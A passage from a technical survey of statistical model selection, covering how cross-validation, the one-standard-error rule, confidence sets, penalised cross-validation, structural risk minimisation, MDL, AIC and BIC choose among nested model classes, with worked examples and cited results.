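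Burman's 1989 correction removes the bias. For each class, the learner takes the cross-validated risk, adds the empirical risk of the predictor fitted to all the data, and subtracts the average empirical risk of the k fold predictors, also measured on all the data. With this correction, the leading factor approaches 1 for any k. However, the result is informative only when the oracle's excess risk falls more slowly than 1/n. This covers the case where no fixed class contains the true density, but not the case where one does.

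Once the bias is gone, the number of folds, k, matters through the variance. Arlot and Lerasle point out that the relevant variance is that of the difference between two classes' scores, not that of each score, because adding the same random number to every class's score would change all the variances without affecting the choice. In their setting, the variance of the difference depends on k roughly as 1 + 4/(k − 1).

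| Folds | Overstatement of estimation error without correction | Variance factor at equal bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 2 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.44 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.21 |
| very many | near 0 | near 1 |

Most of the gain comes from increasing the number of folds from two to five, and going beyond ten adds little. This supports the common advice to use five or ten. However, the exact calculations of the variance factor cover only particular cases, and the argument that lower variance leads to better selection is a heuristic checked with simulations.

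### How accurate is the winner's score?

Besides choosing a class, a learner often wants to know how well the fitted predictor will do. The obvious estimate is its cross-validated risk. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 studies this estimate, and the results are less encouraging than those for choosing a class.

*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026) studies a learner that ignores the inputs and always predicts the more common label in the training sample, which is about the simplest way to use data at all. If the labels are fair coin flips, its true risk is exactly one half, whichever label it predicts. A fresh validation set of size n estimates that risk with a mean squared error of 1/(4n). For k-fold cross-validation, the mean squared error grows in proportion to √k/n. For large n, the paper's formulas give a mean squared error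 1.64 times that of the fresh set with two folds, 1.96 times with five and 2.39 times with ten. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases is therefore about as accurate as a fresh validation set of 420.

Leave-one-out does far worse. Suppose 100 labels split evenly between "yes" and "no". Removing any one label leaves the opposite label in the majority, so a learner that predicts the majority label gets every held-out case wrong. The estimated risk is then 100%, when the true risk is 50%. An even split happens in about 8% of samples, which is enough to make the mean squared error nine times that of a fresh set.

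The lower bound of order √k/n extends to ERM with 0–1 loss in any class with at least two different predictors, because ERM behaves like the majority learner when all the probability is on one input where two predictors disagree and a fair coin decides the label. But this bound is for the worst-case P, and it concerns estimating a risk rather than choosing a predictor. In the coin-flip example, all predictors have the same risk, so every choice is equally good.

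The same instability can sometimes make the learner choose the wrong class. Suppose the two labels are equally likely, one class contains the two constant predictors, each with risk 0.5, and another contains a single predictor with risk 0.6. When a sample has equal numbers of each label, leave-one-out estimates the first class's error at 100%, so the learner picks the second. With 100 cases, this adds less than 0.01 to the expected risk.

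No number of folds is best for every learner. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) splits the error of cross-validation into parts, mainly the covariance between folds and the change in risk when the learner loses a fold of training data. The covariance is the problem for the majority learner. The paper contrasts this with a learner that must recover a linear rule with d unknown coefficients, in arithmetic modulo a prime number. This learner needs at least d cases and is close to guessing with fewer. If d = 100 and the sample has 110 cases, five-fold cross-validation fits on 88 and estimates an error close to that of guessing, although the predictor fitted to all 110 is almost always perfect. Leave-one-out fits on 109 and gives an accurate estimate.

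A learner is stable if small changes to its training data barely change its output. Lei credits Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) with showing that stability alone can justify cross-validated risk estimates, without any measure of complexity. For the majority learner, however, the usual stability bounds get worse with fewer folds, because each fold removes more cases and the majority flips more often, even though the actual error gets smaller.

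Cross-validation can also be less reliable for comparing two learners than for assessing either one. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) compared two fits of the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which sets some of them to zero. The two fits used slightly different penalties. Each is stable on its own, and cross-validation gives an accurate confidence interval for its risk. But the intervals for the difference between the two risks contained the true value far less often than they should. As the sample grows, the two fits converge and the difference in their losses shrinks, but the sensitivity of that difference to single training cases does not shrink fast enough in comparison. More data therefore doesn't fix the problem. Bayle and colleagues proved this for a very favourable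 setting, with independent Gaussian inputs and a truly linear relation with at least one zero coefficient. The result doesn't contradict the oracle inequalities, because picking the worse of two nearly identical fits barely increases the risk. But a confidence interval that favours one of them should be treated with caution.

Selection also makes the winner's score too optimistic, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually low partly by luck. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, measured this on 13 real regression datasets. The winner's score was on average 12.3% below its error on test data for sparse regression, which uses only a few variables, and 10.3% below for decision trees. They also cite much larger gaps from older experiments. In one, Rao and colleagues selected among 100,000 classifiers on random labels and got an average leave-one-out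 error of 16.8%, when the true error was 50%. The choice did no harm, since every candidate was equally useless. In another, Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on 64 validation cases and got an error of about 4% on those cases and 20% on test data. With 64 cases and only ten candidates, the Hoeffding bound allows a gap of 22 percentage points, so this gap of about 16 points is less surprising than it looks.

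Cory-Wright and Gómez propose adding a penalty for instability to each candidate's score. They measure instability by the largest change in the losses when the learner drops any one fold from the training data. An outer round of cross-validation sets the penalty's weight, and a weight of zero gives ordinary cross-validation. On the 13 datasets, the penalty reduced average test error by 5.6% for sparse regression and 6.8% for decision trees. The winner's score also became a more reliable guide to test error, at 5.8% above it for sparse regression and 0.2% above it for decision trees. However, they proved in a simplified model of ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, that the penalty helps when the signal is weak relative to the noise and hurts when it is strong.

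### Averaging several hold-out choices

Ordinary cross-validation averages the scores and then chooses once. *Aggregated Hold-Out* (Maillard, Arlot and Lerasle, 2021) analyses the reverse order, which practitioners were already using. On each of several splits of the data, the learner chooses the predictor with the lowest validation loss, without refitting it. It then averages the chosen predictors.

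For a convex loss such as squared error, the risk of an average of predictors is at most the average of their risks. Aggregated hold-out is therefore never worse in expectation than a single hold-out with the same training size, and the hold-out's oracle inequalities also apply to it. For yes-or-no labels, the learner takes a majority vote of the predictors instead. The vote can differ from the best possible answer only where at least half of the predictors do, so its excess risk is at most twice their average excess risk.

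In simulations, Maillard and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 500 cases each and selected among 18 penalty strengths for a flexible regression method. When the true function was smooth and had one input, averaging the predictors selected on ten splits, each with 80% of the data for training, did about as well as cross-validation. With a discontinuous function of two inputs, averaging with the same settings clearly beat cross-validation. Its average risk was within 0.0003 of the risk of an oracle that picks the best single penalty using all the data. The averaged predictor can beat that oracle on some samples because it need not be one of the candidates.

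These simulations also separated selection from risk estimation. In the smooth case, plain cross-validation with random splits selected best when it trained on only 10% to 40% of the data, although larger training shares gave better risk estimates. The differences within that range were too small to see, so this is hardly a reason to train on so little. (Choosing the shares in order to identify M\* is a different problem.)

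Both methods did less well in a third simulation, where the task was to choose how many neighbours to use in nearest-neighbour classification. The lowest possible error rate was 24.2%, and the oracle came within 0.34 percentage points of it. Cross-validation and majority voting both had at least four times the oracle's excess risk, though at the best settings this amounts to only about one extra error per hundred cases. Voting did better than cross-validation with ten or more splits, and worse with two.

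Maillard and colleagues suggest at least ten splits and 80% of the data for training as safe settings for this kind of regression. Training takes about as much computation as cross-validation with the same number of splits, but predictions can take longer if the chosen predictors can't be merged into one. The method also doesn't choose a single class. In the chain of regressions, one split may lead to a regression with four variables and another to one with seven, and their average has seven variables. That average may predict very well, but it doesn't clearly identify M\*.

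## Does cross-validation pick out the simplest class itself?

In general, cross-validation doesn't pick out the simplest class, however much data there is. As the sample grows, it becomes almost certain to reject every class that doesn't contain a best predictor. But if a larger class has the same risk as M\*, the probability that the learner picks the larger class may never fall to zero. This hardly affects predictions, but it matters to someone who wants to know which variables have an effect or how many communities a network contains.

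### Fitting a constant to noise

Lei (2017), in *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, gives a very simple example with no inputs, where the outcomes Y are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance σ². Class 1 contains only the constant 0, and class 2 contains every constant. The best constant under squared error is the mean, which is 0, so both classes contain h\* and M\* is class 1.

Suppose the learner splits the data once, into $n_t$ training cases and $n_v$ validation cases. Class 1 leaves nothing to fit. In class 2, ERM returns the training mean, a. On a validation case, class 2's loss minus class 1's loss is $(Y-a)^2 - Y^2 = a^2 - 2aY$. If b is the mean of the validation outcomes, the average difference is therefore

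$$a^2 - 2ab$$

The first term is the increase in true error from predicting a instead of 0, and the second is due to chance in the validation sample. The learner picks class 2 whenever the difference is negative, which happens when b has the same sign as a and is more than half its size.

Now write $a = \sigma U/\sqrt{n_t}$ and $b = \sigma V/\sqrt{n_v}$, where U and V are independent standard Gaussians. The learner picks class 2 when V/U is greater than $\tfrac12\sqrt{n_v/n_t}$. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians has a Cauchy distribution, which exceeds a number c with probability ½ − arctan(c)/π. So

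$$P(\text{class 2}) = \frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\left(\frac12\sqrt{\frac{n_v}{n_t}}\right)$$

This formula depends only on the ratio of the two sample sizes, so a learner that trains on 90% of the data over-selects 45% of the time, whether there are 100 cases or 100 million.

Averaging over many splits helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*, analyses the same two classes when the learner averages the scores over all possible splits with a given ratio. His exact condition for picking class 2 amounts to a t-test in which the overall mean must be more than $\sqrt{1+n/n_t}$ estimated standard errors from zero, where n is the total number of cases. The last column of the table gives the resulting probabilities for large samples.

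| Training / validation share | Over-selection, one split | Over-selection, average over all splits |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 45% | 15% |
| 50 / 50 | 35% | 8% |
| 10 / 90 | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1 / 99 | 6% | practically 0 |

Similar algebra shows that the probability of over-selection in k-fold cross-validation is 33% with two folds, 21% with five and 18% with ten, at every sample size. For leave-one-out, it approaches 16% as the sample grows.

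These figures are for one surplus class. In the 20-variable example, 15 classes beyond M\* tie with it, and each adds another chance of selecting too large a class. A standard random-walk calculation gives a total probability of over-selection of nearly 30% for leave-one-out with a large sample.

The excess risk is tiny, though. With 1,000 cases, σ = 1, a single 90/10 split and a refit on all the data, the learner's expected excess risk is about 0.0006, compared with 0.001 for always using class 2 and zero for always using M\*. With 10,000 cases, the first two figures are ten times smaller, but 45% of the time the learner still picks class 2.

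### A gap in a convergence proof

Marcondes and Peixoto state two results about the class that cross-validation selects. One is that its risk equals the risk of M\* with a probability that tends to one. This is correct. If every class's estimated risk differs from its true risk by less than half the risk gap ε\*, any class without a best predictor has a higher estimated risk than M\*, so cross-validation can't select it. VC theory bounds the probability that this condition fails. For yes-or-no predictors, a chain whose largest class has VC dimension 5, a risk gap of 0.1 and five folds, the bound guarantees a 95% probability of selecting a class with the same risk as M\* only with about 22 million cases.

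The noise example contradicts the other result, that the selected class converges to M\* itself with probability one, both for a single validation sample and for k-fold cross-validation. The proof, in the July 2026 version of the paper, first shows that the estimated risks converge to the true risks. The learner does select M\* if the estimated risks *equal* the true ones, but the proof then concludes that the probability of equality tends to one. That doesn't follow, because an error can shrink forever without reaching zero. In the noise example, the probability of exact equality is zero at every sample size. The choice between the two classes depends on the sign of a difference of order 1/n, and this sign stays random however small the difference becomes. Marcondes and Peixoto themselves remark, just before the theorem, that a larger class with the same risk may get a lower estimated risk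 than M\*.

Marcondes and Peixoto's theorem is for bounded losses, and squared error is unbounded when outcomes are Gaussian, so a strict counterexample needs bounded outcomes. Let the outcome be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and take three classes: the constant 0 alone, all constants from −1 to 1, and the constant 1 alone. The squared error is then at most 4. The risks of the three classes are 1, 1 and 2, so ε\* exists and equals 1. The class of all constants has VC dimension 2 and the class of the constant 0 has VC dimension 1, so M\* is the constant 0 alone. By the central limit theorem, the distributions of the training and validation means become closer to Gaussian as the sample grows, and the probability of over-selection approaches the figures above. The proof of their parallel theorem for unbounded losses has the same error.

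The claim holds in two special cases. In the first, no larger class has the same risk as M\*, so matching that risk means selecting M\*. In a nested chain, this happens only if M\* is the largest class.

The other case is a finite H with a unique best predictor. Suppose the learner in the coin example may use only multiples of 0.1. ERM in the class of constants then returns 0 whenever the training mean is within 0.05 of zero, which happens about 87% of the time with 900 training cases and practically always with 10,000. The two classes then return the same predictor and their scores tie exactly. Marcondes and Peixoto's rule breaks the tie in favour of the lower VC dimension, which gives M\*. (A computer stores numbers to finite precision, so in practice H is always finite, but the steps are far too small for this to help at any realistic sample size.)

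The gap in the proof doesn't affect the first result, so the bound on the probability that the selected class has an approximation error above zero still holds.

### Setting more data aside for validation

In the formula for one split, over-selection disappears only if $n_v/n_t$ grows without limit. Shao proved in 1993 that the same requirement applies to linear regression in general. To identify the smallest correct class, the share of cases used for validation must tend to one while the number of training cases still grows without limit. Yang shows that in the two-class example these conditions are necessary and sufficient, even when the learner averages over all splits.

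The training sample has to grow, or the learner may miss a real effect. Suppose the true mean is 0.3 instead of 0, so M\* is class 2. With σ = 1 and 1,000 cases, a single split gives the following results.

| Training / validation cases | Picks class 2 when the mean is 0 (wrong) | Picks class 2 when the mean is 0.3 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 45% | 93% |
| 500 / 500 | 35% | 99.9% |
| 100 / 900 | 19% | 99% |
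| 10 / 990 | 6% | 65% |

With 10 training cases, the fitted constant is often so far off that predicting 0 does better, even though the true mean is nearly ten standard errors from zero in the full sample. Reducing over-selection to 1% with a single split would take about 4,050 validation cases per training case.

*The restricted consistency property of leave-n_v-out cross-validation* (Feng and Yu, 2013) applies Shao's idea to problems that may have more variables than cases. The method first runs the Lasso or a similar penalised regression on all the data to produce a short list of variable sets. It then refits each set without a penalty on many small training samples, scores each fit on the large remainder of the data, and averages the scores. Using one list for all splits also avoids a problem with ordinary k-fold cross-validation, where the same position on the list can refer to a different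 set of variables in each fold.

Feng and Yu's target, the smallest set on the list that includes every relevant variable, is close to M\*. In their illustration, five of 100 variables matter, and the list contains sets made up of the first three, first four, first six and first seven variables. The true set is missing, so the target is the first six. They prove that their method finds such a target with probability tending to one. The guarantee depends on the list, and the target on a poor list may include many useless variables.

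Shao's condition applies when the excess risk of every competing class falls as 1/n. Yang proved that ordinary splits can be enough for methods that learn more slowly. Suppose the worse of two fitted predictors has excess risk r, and the better one's is smaller by a constant factor. On $n_v$ validation cases, the noise in the comparison is roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{r/n_v}$, so the comparison is reliable when $r\,n_v$ is large. For two correct linear regressions fitted to $n_t$ cases, r is about $1/n_t$, so $r\,n_v$ is about $n_v/n_t$, which stays constant under any split in fixed proportions. Flexible methods such as smoothing splines, which fit a smooth curve without a fixed formula, learn more slowly. If r falls only as $1/\sqrt{n_t}$, then $r\,n_v$ keeps growing under a 50/50 split. A validation sample of about √n·ln n cases is then enough in the long run, or about 900 out of 10,000. The theorem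 also requires a limit on how large the fitted functions' errors can be at individual points.

Yang's simulations fit this account. He compared a straight line, a quadratic and a smoothing spline on samples of 100 to 1,600 cases. When the true function was a straight line, the line and the quadratic both converged at the fast rate, and more data did not improve the choice between them at a fixed split. When the true function was quadratic, more data did improve the choice. When it was a line with a sharp dip, only the spline could fit it, and cross-validation with repeated 90/10 splits selected the spline with little difficulty.

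*Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (2019) similarly concludes that cross-validation can pick the better of two methods almost perfectly in large samples, if their learning rates satisfy a certain condition. It can do so even though noise unrelated to the method dominates each score. The noise is the same for both methods, so it largely cancels when their scores are compared. This result does not help with the chain of regressions, because M\* and every larger class learn at the fast rate.

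### The one-standard-error rule

Most people use five or ten folds and don't want to train on only a small fraction of the data, so a popular alternative is to keep the folds and change how the class is chosen. Under the one-standard-error rule, the learner finds the class with the lowest cross-validated risk, estimates the standard error of that risk, and picks the simplest class whose cross-validated risk is within one standard error of the lowest. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) traces the rule to Breiman and colleagues, who used it in 1984 to choose the size of regression trees.

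In the noise example, the rule almost eliminates over-selection. With σ = 1, the squared error of a Gaussian outcome has variance 2, so the standard error of a score is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. At 1,000 cases this is 0.045, while the two classes' scores typically differ by about 0.001.

Such a wide margin also removes real effects. In the 20-variable example, the four-variable class has a risk only 0.01 above that of M\*. The standard error of a score falls below 0.01 at about 20,000 cases, and until then the rule usually drops the fifth variable, even though including it improves predictions on average from 107 cases onwards. The rule uses the standard error of one score, but the choice depends on the difference between two scores, which is much less noisy. At 20,000 cases, the difference of 0.01 is about seven times its own standard error.

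This problem arose in nuclear physics. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation to decide how many resonances, or peaks, to fit to nuclear reaction data. The original rule selected far too few. A modified rule, which allows for the correlation between the scores, came close to the true number, especially at energies below 1.5 keV.

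*Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019) points out that there is little theory about which classes the original rule selects. In one of the paper's comparisons, the rule chose models half the size of those with the lowest score. In a simulation based on diabetes data, it had about the same effect as training on 23% of the cases. This suggests the rule works partly like Shao's remedy, by favouring classes that do well with less data.

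Results from 2026 are mixed. *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026) studies Lasso regressions fitted at separate sites and then averaged. It measures variable selection by the F1 score, which is 1 when the selected variables are exactly the true ones and 0 when none of them are. For a method that drops small coefficients, the rule raised F1 from 0.27 to 0.50 in the baseline simulation and increased the test error by about 6%. But with weak signals, the rule lowered F1 by 0.26 and selected no variables in 98% of runs. With ten sites, it selected none in 76% of runs.

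### Cross-validation with confidence

Lei replaces the fixed margin with a statistical test of the differences between scores. For each class, the null hypothesis is that its fitted predictor has the lowest risk of all the candidates. With one split, the test for a class M works as follows.

1. On every validation case, subtract each rival's loss from M's loss.
2. For each rival, divide the average difference by its standard error, and keep the largest of these ratios. A large positive value means that some rival clearly beats M.
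3. Multiply the centred differences by random Gaussian numbers, recompute the largest ratio, and repeat this many times. This shows how large the ratio tends to be when no rival is really better.
4. Reject M if its ratio is among the largest 5% of the simulated ones.

The classes that survive form a confidence set, and the learner picks the smallest class in it. The k-fold procedure is similar, but it centres the differences within each fold. The extra computation is modest because the learner doesn't refit any predictor.

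In the noise example, a test at the 5% level reduces over-selection with a single 90/10 split from 45% to about 4%. The next table compares the three ways of choosing, each with five folds. The last column gives a rough estimate of the sample size at which a learner choosing only between M\* and the four-variable class picks M\* half the time in the 20-variable example.

| Choice | Over-selection in the noise example | Cases needed to keep the fifth variable half the time |
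|---|---|---|
| lowest score | 21% | 200 |
| smallest class in the confidence set | under 0.1% | 1,500 |
| one-standard-error rule (100 cases or more) | under 0.1% | 20,000 |

In this example, the confidence set protects against over-selection about as well as the one-standard-error rule and needs far fewer cases. It is still much too cautious for a learner who only wants good predictions. The test needs a larger difference to reject a class when there are more candidates, so the full chain requires more than 1,500 cases.

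Lei proved that, for a single split, the confidence set contains the best fitted predictor with probability at least about 95% in large samples, provided the loss differences do not have heavy tails. This guarantee is about fitted predictors, so it doesn't depend on any class being correct. Lei also proved that, for linear regression with a fixed number of variables, the smallest class in the confidence set is the true one with probability tending to one, if the true set of variables is among the candidates. This second result covers ordinary five- or ten-fold cross-validation, but it requires the level of the test to fall slowly towards zero as the sample grows, although Lei recommends 5% in practice.

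In simulations with four optional variables and 16 candidate subsets, Lei's method did worse than its competitors with 40 cases, because it often left out variables that mattered. With 320 cases, it found the true subset every time. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation did not improve with more data.

In a 2025 review, Lei calls such sets a rigorous counterpart to heuristics like the one-standard-error rule. They are also useful without the final step of picking the smallest class. If the data can't separate six candidates, listing all six is more accurate than naming a single winner. The review also covers an online form of cross-validation, in which the learner predicts each new case from the earlier ones and adds up the losses. Under stability conditions this can identify the best candidate, even though it is similar to leave-one-out. It works in the noise example because class 2's accumulated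 extra loss grows like ln n, while the typical size of the random part grows only like √(ln n).

*Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) constructs confidence sets for the best candidate that allow for exact ties and highly correlated losses. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) develops another construction and compares it with the model confidence set that Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2011. Both kinds of set are designed to contain the candidate with the lowest risk, so a learner who wants M\* must still add a preference for small classes.

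*Model-Free Machine Learning and Inference in High-Dimensional Binary Classification via Repro Samples* (2025) presents methods for identifying the true set of variables directly. For each candidate set, one of its algorithms simulates new labels from the fitted model and reruns the selection on them. It keeps the candidate if the set selected from the real data would not be surprising under that model. This algorithm assumes that one of the candidate models generated the labels, a much stronger assumption than M\* requires.

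### Adding a penalty to the cross-validated risk

A more direct repair is to charge each class for its complexity. The learner adds a penalty to every cross-validated risk and picks the class with the lowest total:

$$\hat L(\mathcal M) + \lambda_n\, d(\mathcal M)$$

Here d(M) measures the complexity of the class and λₙ sets the price. In the noise example the two scores differ by an amount of order 1/n, so a penalty that shrinks more slowly than 1/n eventually prevents over-selection. To avoid excluding h\*, the penalty must also become small compared with the risk gap ε\*. (Dropping cross-validation and penalising the training error instead leads to criteria such as AIC and BIC, the subject of "Can a complexity penalty do the job instead?".)

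Yang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *Penalized Network Cross-Validation for Nested Models by Edge-Sampling*, worked this out for networks. A typical problem is to decide how many communities a network has when the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their communities. The method hides a random share of the node pairs, usually 10%, fits each candidate to the rest, measures the squared error on the hidden pairs, and adds the penalty to that error.

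The theory requires λₙ to lie between two rates. It must exceed the estimation error and noise of classes that are too large, but stay below the extra error of classes that are too small. Under these conditions, the method selects the smallest correct class with probability tending to one. For choosing the number of communities, this holds even when the candidates range up to the number of nodes.

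The paper's clearest evidence comes from networks with three communities and only two link probabilities, one within communities and one between them. The more general class allows a different probability for every pair of communities. Without the penalty, the method chose the simpler class at most about 90% of the time, even with 2,000 nodes. With the penalty, that rate approached 100%.

The advantage was less clear when the larger class instead let some nodes have more links than others in the same community. With five communities and 6,000 nodes, the penalised method was right in 98% of simulations. An earlier method, which also hides node pairs but uses no penalty, was right in 99% to 100%. With three communities and 300 nodes, when the larger class was correct, the penalised method chose it in 21% of simulations and the earlier method in 35%.

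The theory determines how fast λₙ should shrink but not its size at a given n. Yang and colleagues recommend multiplying their formula by 0.001 for some comparisons, and a different formula by 0.1 for others. Such constants don't matter in the limit, but on a real network they can determine which class is selected. On a network of 105 political books, linked when people often bought them together, the method combined with another estimator chose four communities. The hand-made labels have only three categories, and the method split the liberal books in two. The choice was stable across a wide range of splits, but nobody knows the distribution that produced the network, so we can't conclude from this stability that the selected class is M\*.

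## Can a complexity penalty do the job instead?

The learner can also choose a class without a validation sample. It fits every class once to all the data, adds a penalty for complexity to each class's training error, and picks the class with the lowest total. This makes fuller use of the data and takes less computation than cross-validation, but the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Increasing the penalty reduces over-selection but can also exclude weak effects that are real.

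### Structural risk minimisation

The ideal penalty would be the fitted predictor's optimism, $L(\hat h_{\mathcal M}) - L_N(\hat h_{\mathcal M})$, because adding it to the training error gives the risk. The learner can't compute the optimism, but VC theory gives an upper bound on it. In 1974, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed using such a bound as the penalty and called the method structural risk minimisation (SRM).

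For yes-or-no predictors and a chain of classes with VC dimensions d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, one version of the penalty comes from Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*:

$$\text{pen}(\mathcal M) = 2\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2eN/d) + \ln(9N/\delta)}{N}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk of every predictor in every class with d < N is within this distance of its risk. Suppose this holds, and let $\hat{\mathcal M}$ be the class with the lowest total. For any class M in the chain with best predictor $h_{\mathcal M}$,

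$$L(\hat h_{\hat{\mathcal M}}) \le L_N(\hat h_{\hat{\mathcal M}}) + \text{pen}(\hat{\mathcal M}) \le L_N(\hat h_{\mathcal M}) + \text{pen}(\mathcal M) \le L_N(h_{\mathcal M}) + \text{pen}(\mathcal M) \le L(\mathcal M) + 2\,\text{pen}(\mathcal M)$$

The first and last steps use the bound on the gap between empirical risk and risk. The second step holds because $\hat{\mathcal M}$ has the lowest total of empirical risk and penalty, and the third because ERM returns the predictor with the lowest empirical risk in M. Since M was arbitrary, the final predictor's risk is at most the smallest value of L(M) + 2 pen(M) over the chain.

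The minimum includes M\*, so the risk is at most L(h\*) + 2 pen(M\*), even though the learner doesn't know which class M\* is. Knowing it would improve the guarantee only slightly. If M\* has VC dimension 5, then with 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05 the risk is guaranteed to be within 0.31 of the best. The same theory gives 0.29 for a learner who knew M\* from the start. If a smaller class has a lower sum at this sample size, the bound of 0.31 improves.

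A guarantee of 0.31 is poor for 10,000 cases. The penalty has to cover the worst predictor in the class under the worst distribution, so it is usually far larger than the optimism of the fitted predictor. Here it is 0.16 for d = 5 and 0.26 for d = 20, so the learner moves from the smaller class to the larger only if doing so lowers the training error by nearly 11 percentage points. If the true difference in risk is five points, the learner needs nearly 60,000 cases to make the move. Arlot and Celisse call SRM "often too pessimistic" for this reason. Penalties based on local Rademacher complexities, which depend only on the better predictors in a class, are closer to the optimism but can contain unknown constants.

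The large penalty does help with identification. A class larger than M\* with the same risk can lower the training error by chance, but only by an amount of order 1/√N. The difference between the two classes' penalties shrinks more slowly, by a factor of √ln N, so if the list of classes is finite, over-selection eventually disappears as N grows.

SRM also requires the VC dimension of each class, which is often unknown. Vapnik and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it in 1994. The learner splits a sample in two and finds the largest difference between the average losses on the two halves. Theory predicts roughly how this difference should depend on the sample size and the VC dimension, so the learner repeats the measurement at several sample sizes and chooses the VC dimension that best fits the results. McDonald and colleagues proved in 2011 that the estimate converges to the true value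 for classifiers. *Model Selection via the VC Dimension* (Mpoudeu and Clarke, 2018) reports that few people used the method because it was too unstable. Mpoudeu and Clarke extended it to regression by dividing the range of the loss into intervals, and added a second layer of resampling to stabilize the estimate. The learner then picks the class whose VC dimension is closest to the estimate. In their comparisons, this did about as well as cross-validation, AIC and BIC. If the classes don't form a chain, the learner must first build one, for example by ordering the variables by their correlation with the outcome.

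### An experiment from 1997

Kearns and colleagues compared selection methods directly when such comparisons were rare. Their inputs were uniform between 0 and 1. The true label alternated between "yes" and "no" over 100 stripes of equal width, and a random 20% of the training labels were wrong. Class d contained the functions whose label changes at most d times, so the right choice was about d = 100. This was one of the few problems for which exact ERM was fast enough to run on thousands of cases.

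They compared three methods:

- A variant of SRM due to Vapnik. They dropped its logarithmic factor, which had made it uncompetitive.
- Minimum description length (MDL), which picks the class whose fitted predictor, together with a list of its training errors, takes the fewest bits to write down.
- A single hold-out sample of 10% of the cases, with no refit.

| Sample size | SRM variant | MDL | Hold-out | Lowest error |
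|---|---|---|---|---|
| below about 1,000 | too few label changes (about 40 at 500 cases) | fits every label, noise included (about 200 changes at 500 cases) | in between | MDL |
| about 1,000 to 2,500 | reaches 100 by about 1,500 cases | still fits every label; error stuck near 20% | in between | SRM variant |
| above about 2,500 | stays at 100 | falls abruptly to 100 | overshoots 100 somewhat | SRM variant and MDL, by a little |

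The abrupt change in MDL follows from its formula. With 2,000 cases, a function that fits every label needs about 676 changes and takes 0.92 bits per case to describe. A function with the right number of changes, and 20% errors, takes 1.01 bits, so MDL selects the one that fits every label. With 4,000 cases, the description lengths are 0.91 and 0.89 bits, so MDL selects the right class. Noisier labels delay the switch. When 40% of the labels were wrong, MDL was still fitting the noise at 15,000 cases.

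Adjusting the penalties didn't help. Halving the SRM variant's penalty improved its results on small samples, but with more data it began to fit noise and took longer than MDL to return to 100. Increasing MDL's penalty made it add too few label changes. The hold-out sample was not the best method at any sample size, but it was always fairly close to the best and clearly beat each penalty where that penalty did badly.

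Kearns and colleagues supported this with two theorems. One shows that the risk of the model chosen by hold-out is at most the risk that any other selection rule would achieve using the training part alone, plus a term that shrinks as the validation sample grows. This bound is of little use when the learner needed the withheld cases, as with the modular arithmetic rule that no learner can learn from fewer than d cases.

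The other theorem concerns any penalty that depends only on the training error and the ratio d/N. For every sample size N, there are two problems for which a rule using such a penalty must do badly on at least one, whereas choosing the class with a hold-out sample works well on both. In one problem, the true label is constant but noisy, so training error falls steadily as the class grows, although the smallest class is best. In the other, the label depends on whether the sum of N/2 binary inputs is odd or even, and training error barely moves until the class includes all N/2 inputs, when it drops to zero. A rule that selects the class with N/2 inputs in the second problem will also fit noise in the first. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for SRM, because at d = N/2 the penalty is above 1 and the guarantee is empty. The two problems are extreme and depend on N, so the theorem gives little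 indication of how often penalties fail in practice.

The experiment used one artificial task and particular versions of each rule, and it predates much of the theory of cross-validation. It supports the claim that a fixed penalty can fail badly more strongly than it supports using any of these methods today.

### AIC and BIC

Statisticians more often use two much smaller penalties. Akaike introduced his information criterion (AIC) in 1973 and Schwarz the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978. For a class with p parameters and n cases,

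$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln(\text{maximum likelihood}) + 2p, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ln(\text{maximum likelihood}) + p\ln n$$

The likelihood is the probability or density that a fitted model assigns to the observed data. The learner picks the class with the lowest criterion value. For least squares with Gaussian noise, the first term is n times the logarithm of the mean squared training error, plus a constant.

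In a large sample, fitting one more parameter improves the first term of AIC by about 1 on average through chance alone, and worsens the same quantity on fresh data by about 1, so the first term is too optimistic by about 2 per parameter. AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter corrects for this, so AIC, like leave-one-out, estimates the risk of the fitted predictor nearly without bias. BIC's penalty is larger by design once n is 8 or higher.

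Suppose the learner is deciding whether to add one parameter whose true value is zero. In a large Gaussian sample, adding it lowers the first term by an amount distributed like Z², where Z is a standard Gaussian. AIC adds the parameter if Z² is above 2, which happens 16% of the time at any n. BIC adds it if Z² is above ln n, which happens 3% of the time at n = 100 and 0.2% of the time at n = 10,000.

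The 16% is also the limit for leave-one-out in the noise example. BIC, too, corresponds to a form of cross-validation. A learner that averages over all splits adds the useless constant when Z² exceeds about 1 + n/n_t, where n_t is the number of training cases. This threshold equals BIC's, ln n, when n_t is n/(ln n − 1). With 1,000 cases, BIC therefore acts roughly like cross-validation that trains on 169 cases and validates on 831. As n grows, this split meets Shao's condition.

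In the 20-variable example with 1,000 cases, the total probability of over-selection is about 29% for AIC and 0.9% for BIC. But BIC needs more data to detect weak effects. A learner choosing between M\* and the four-variable class needs about 200 cases under AIC and about 650 under BIC to keep the fifth variable half the time.

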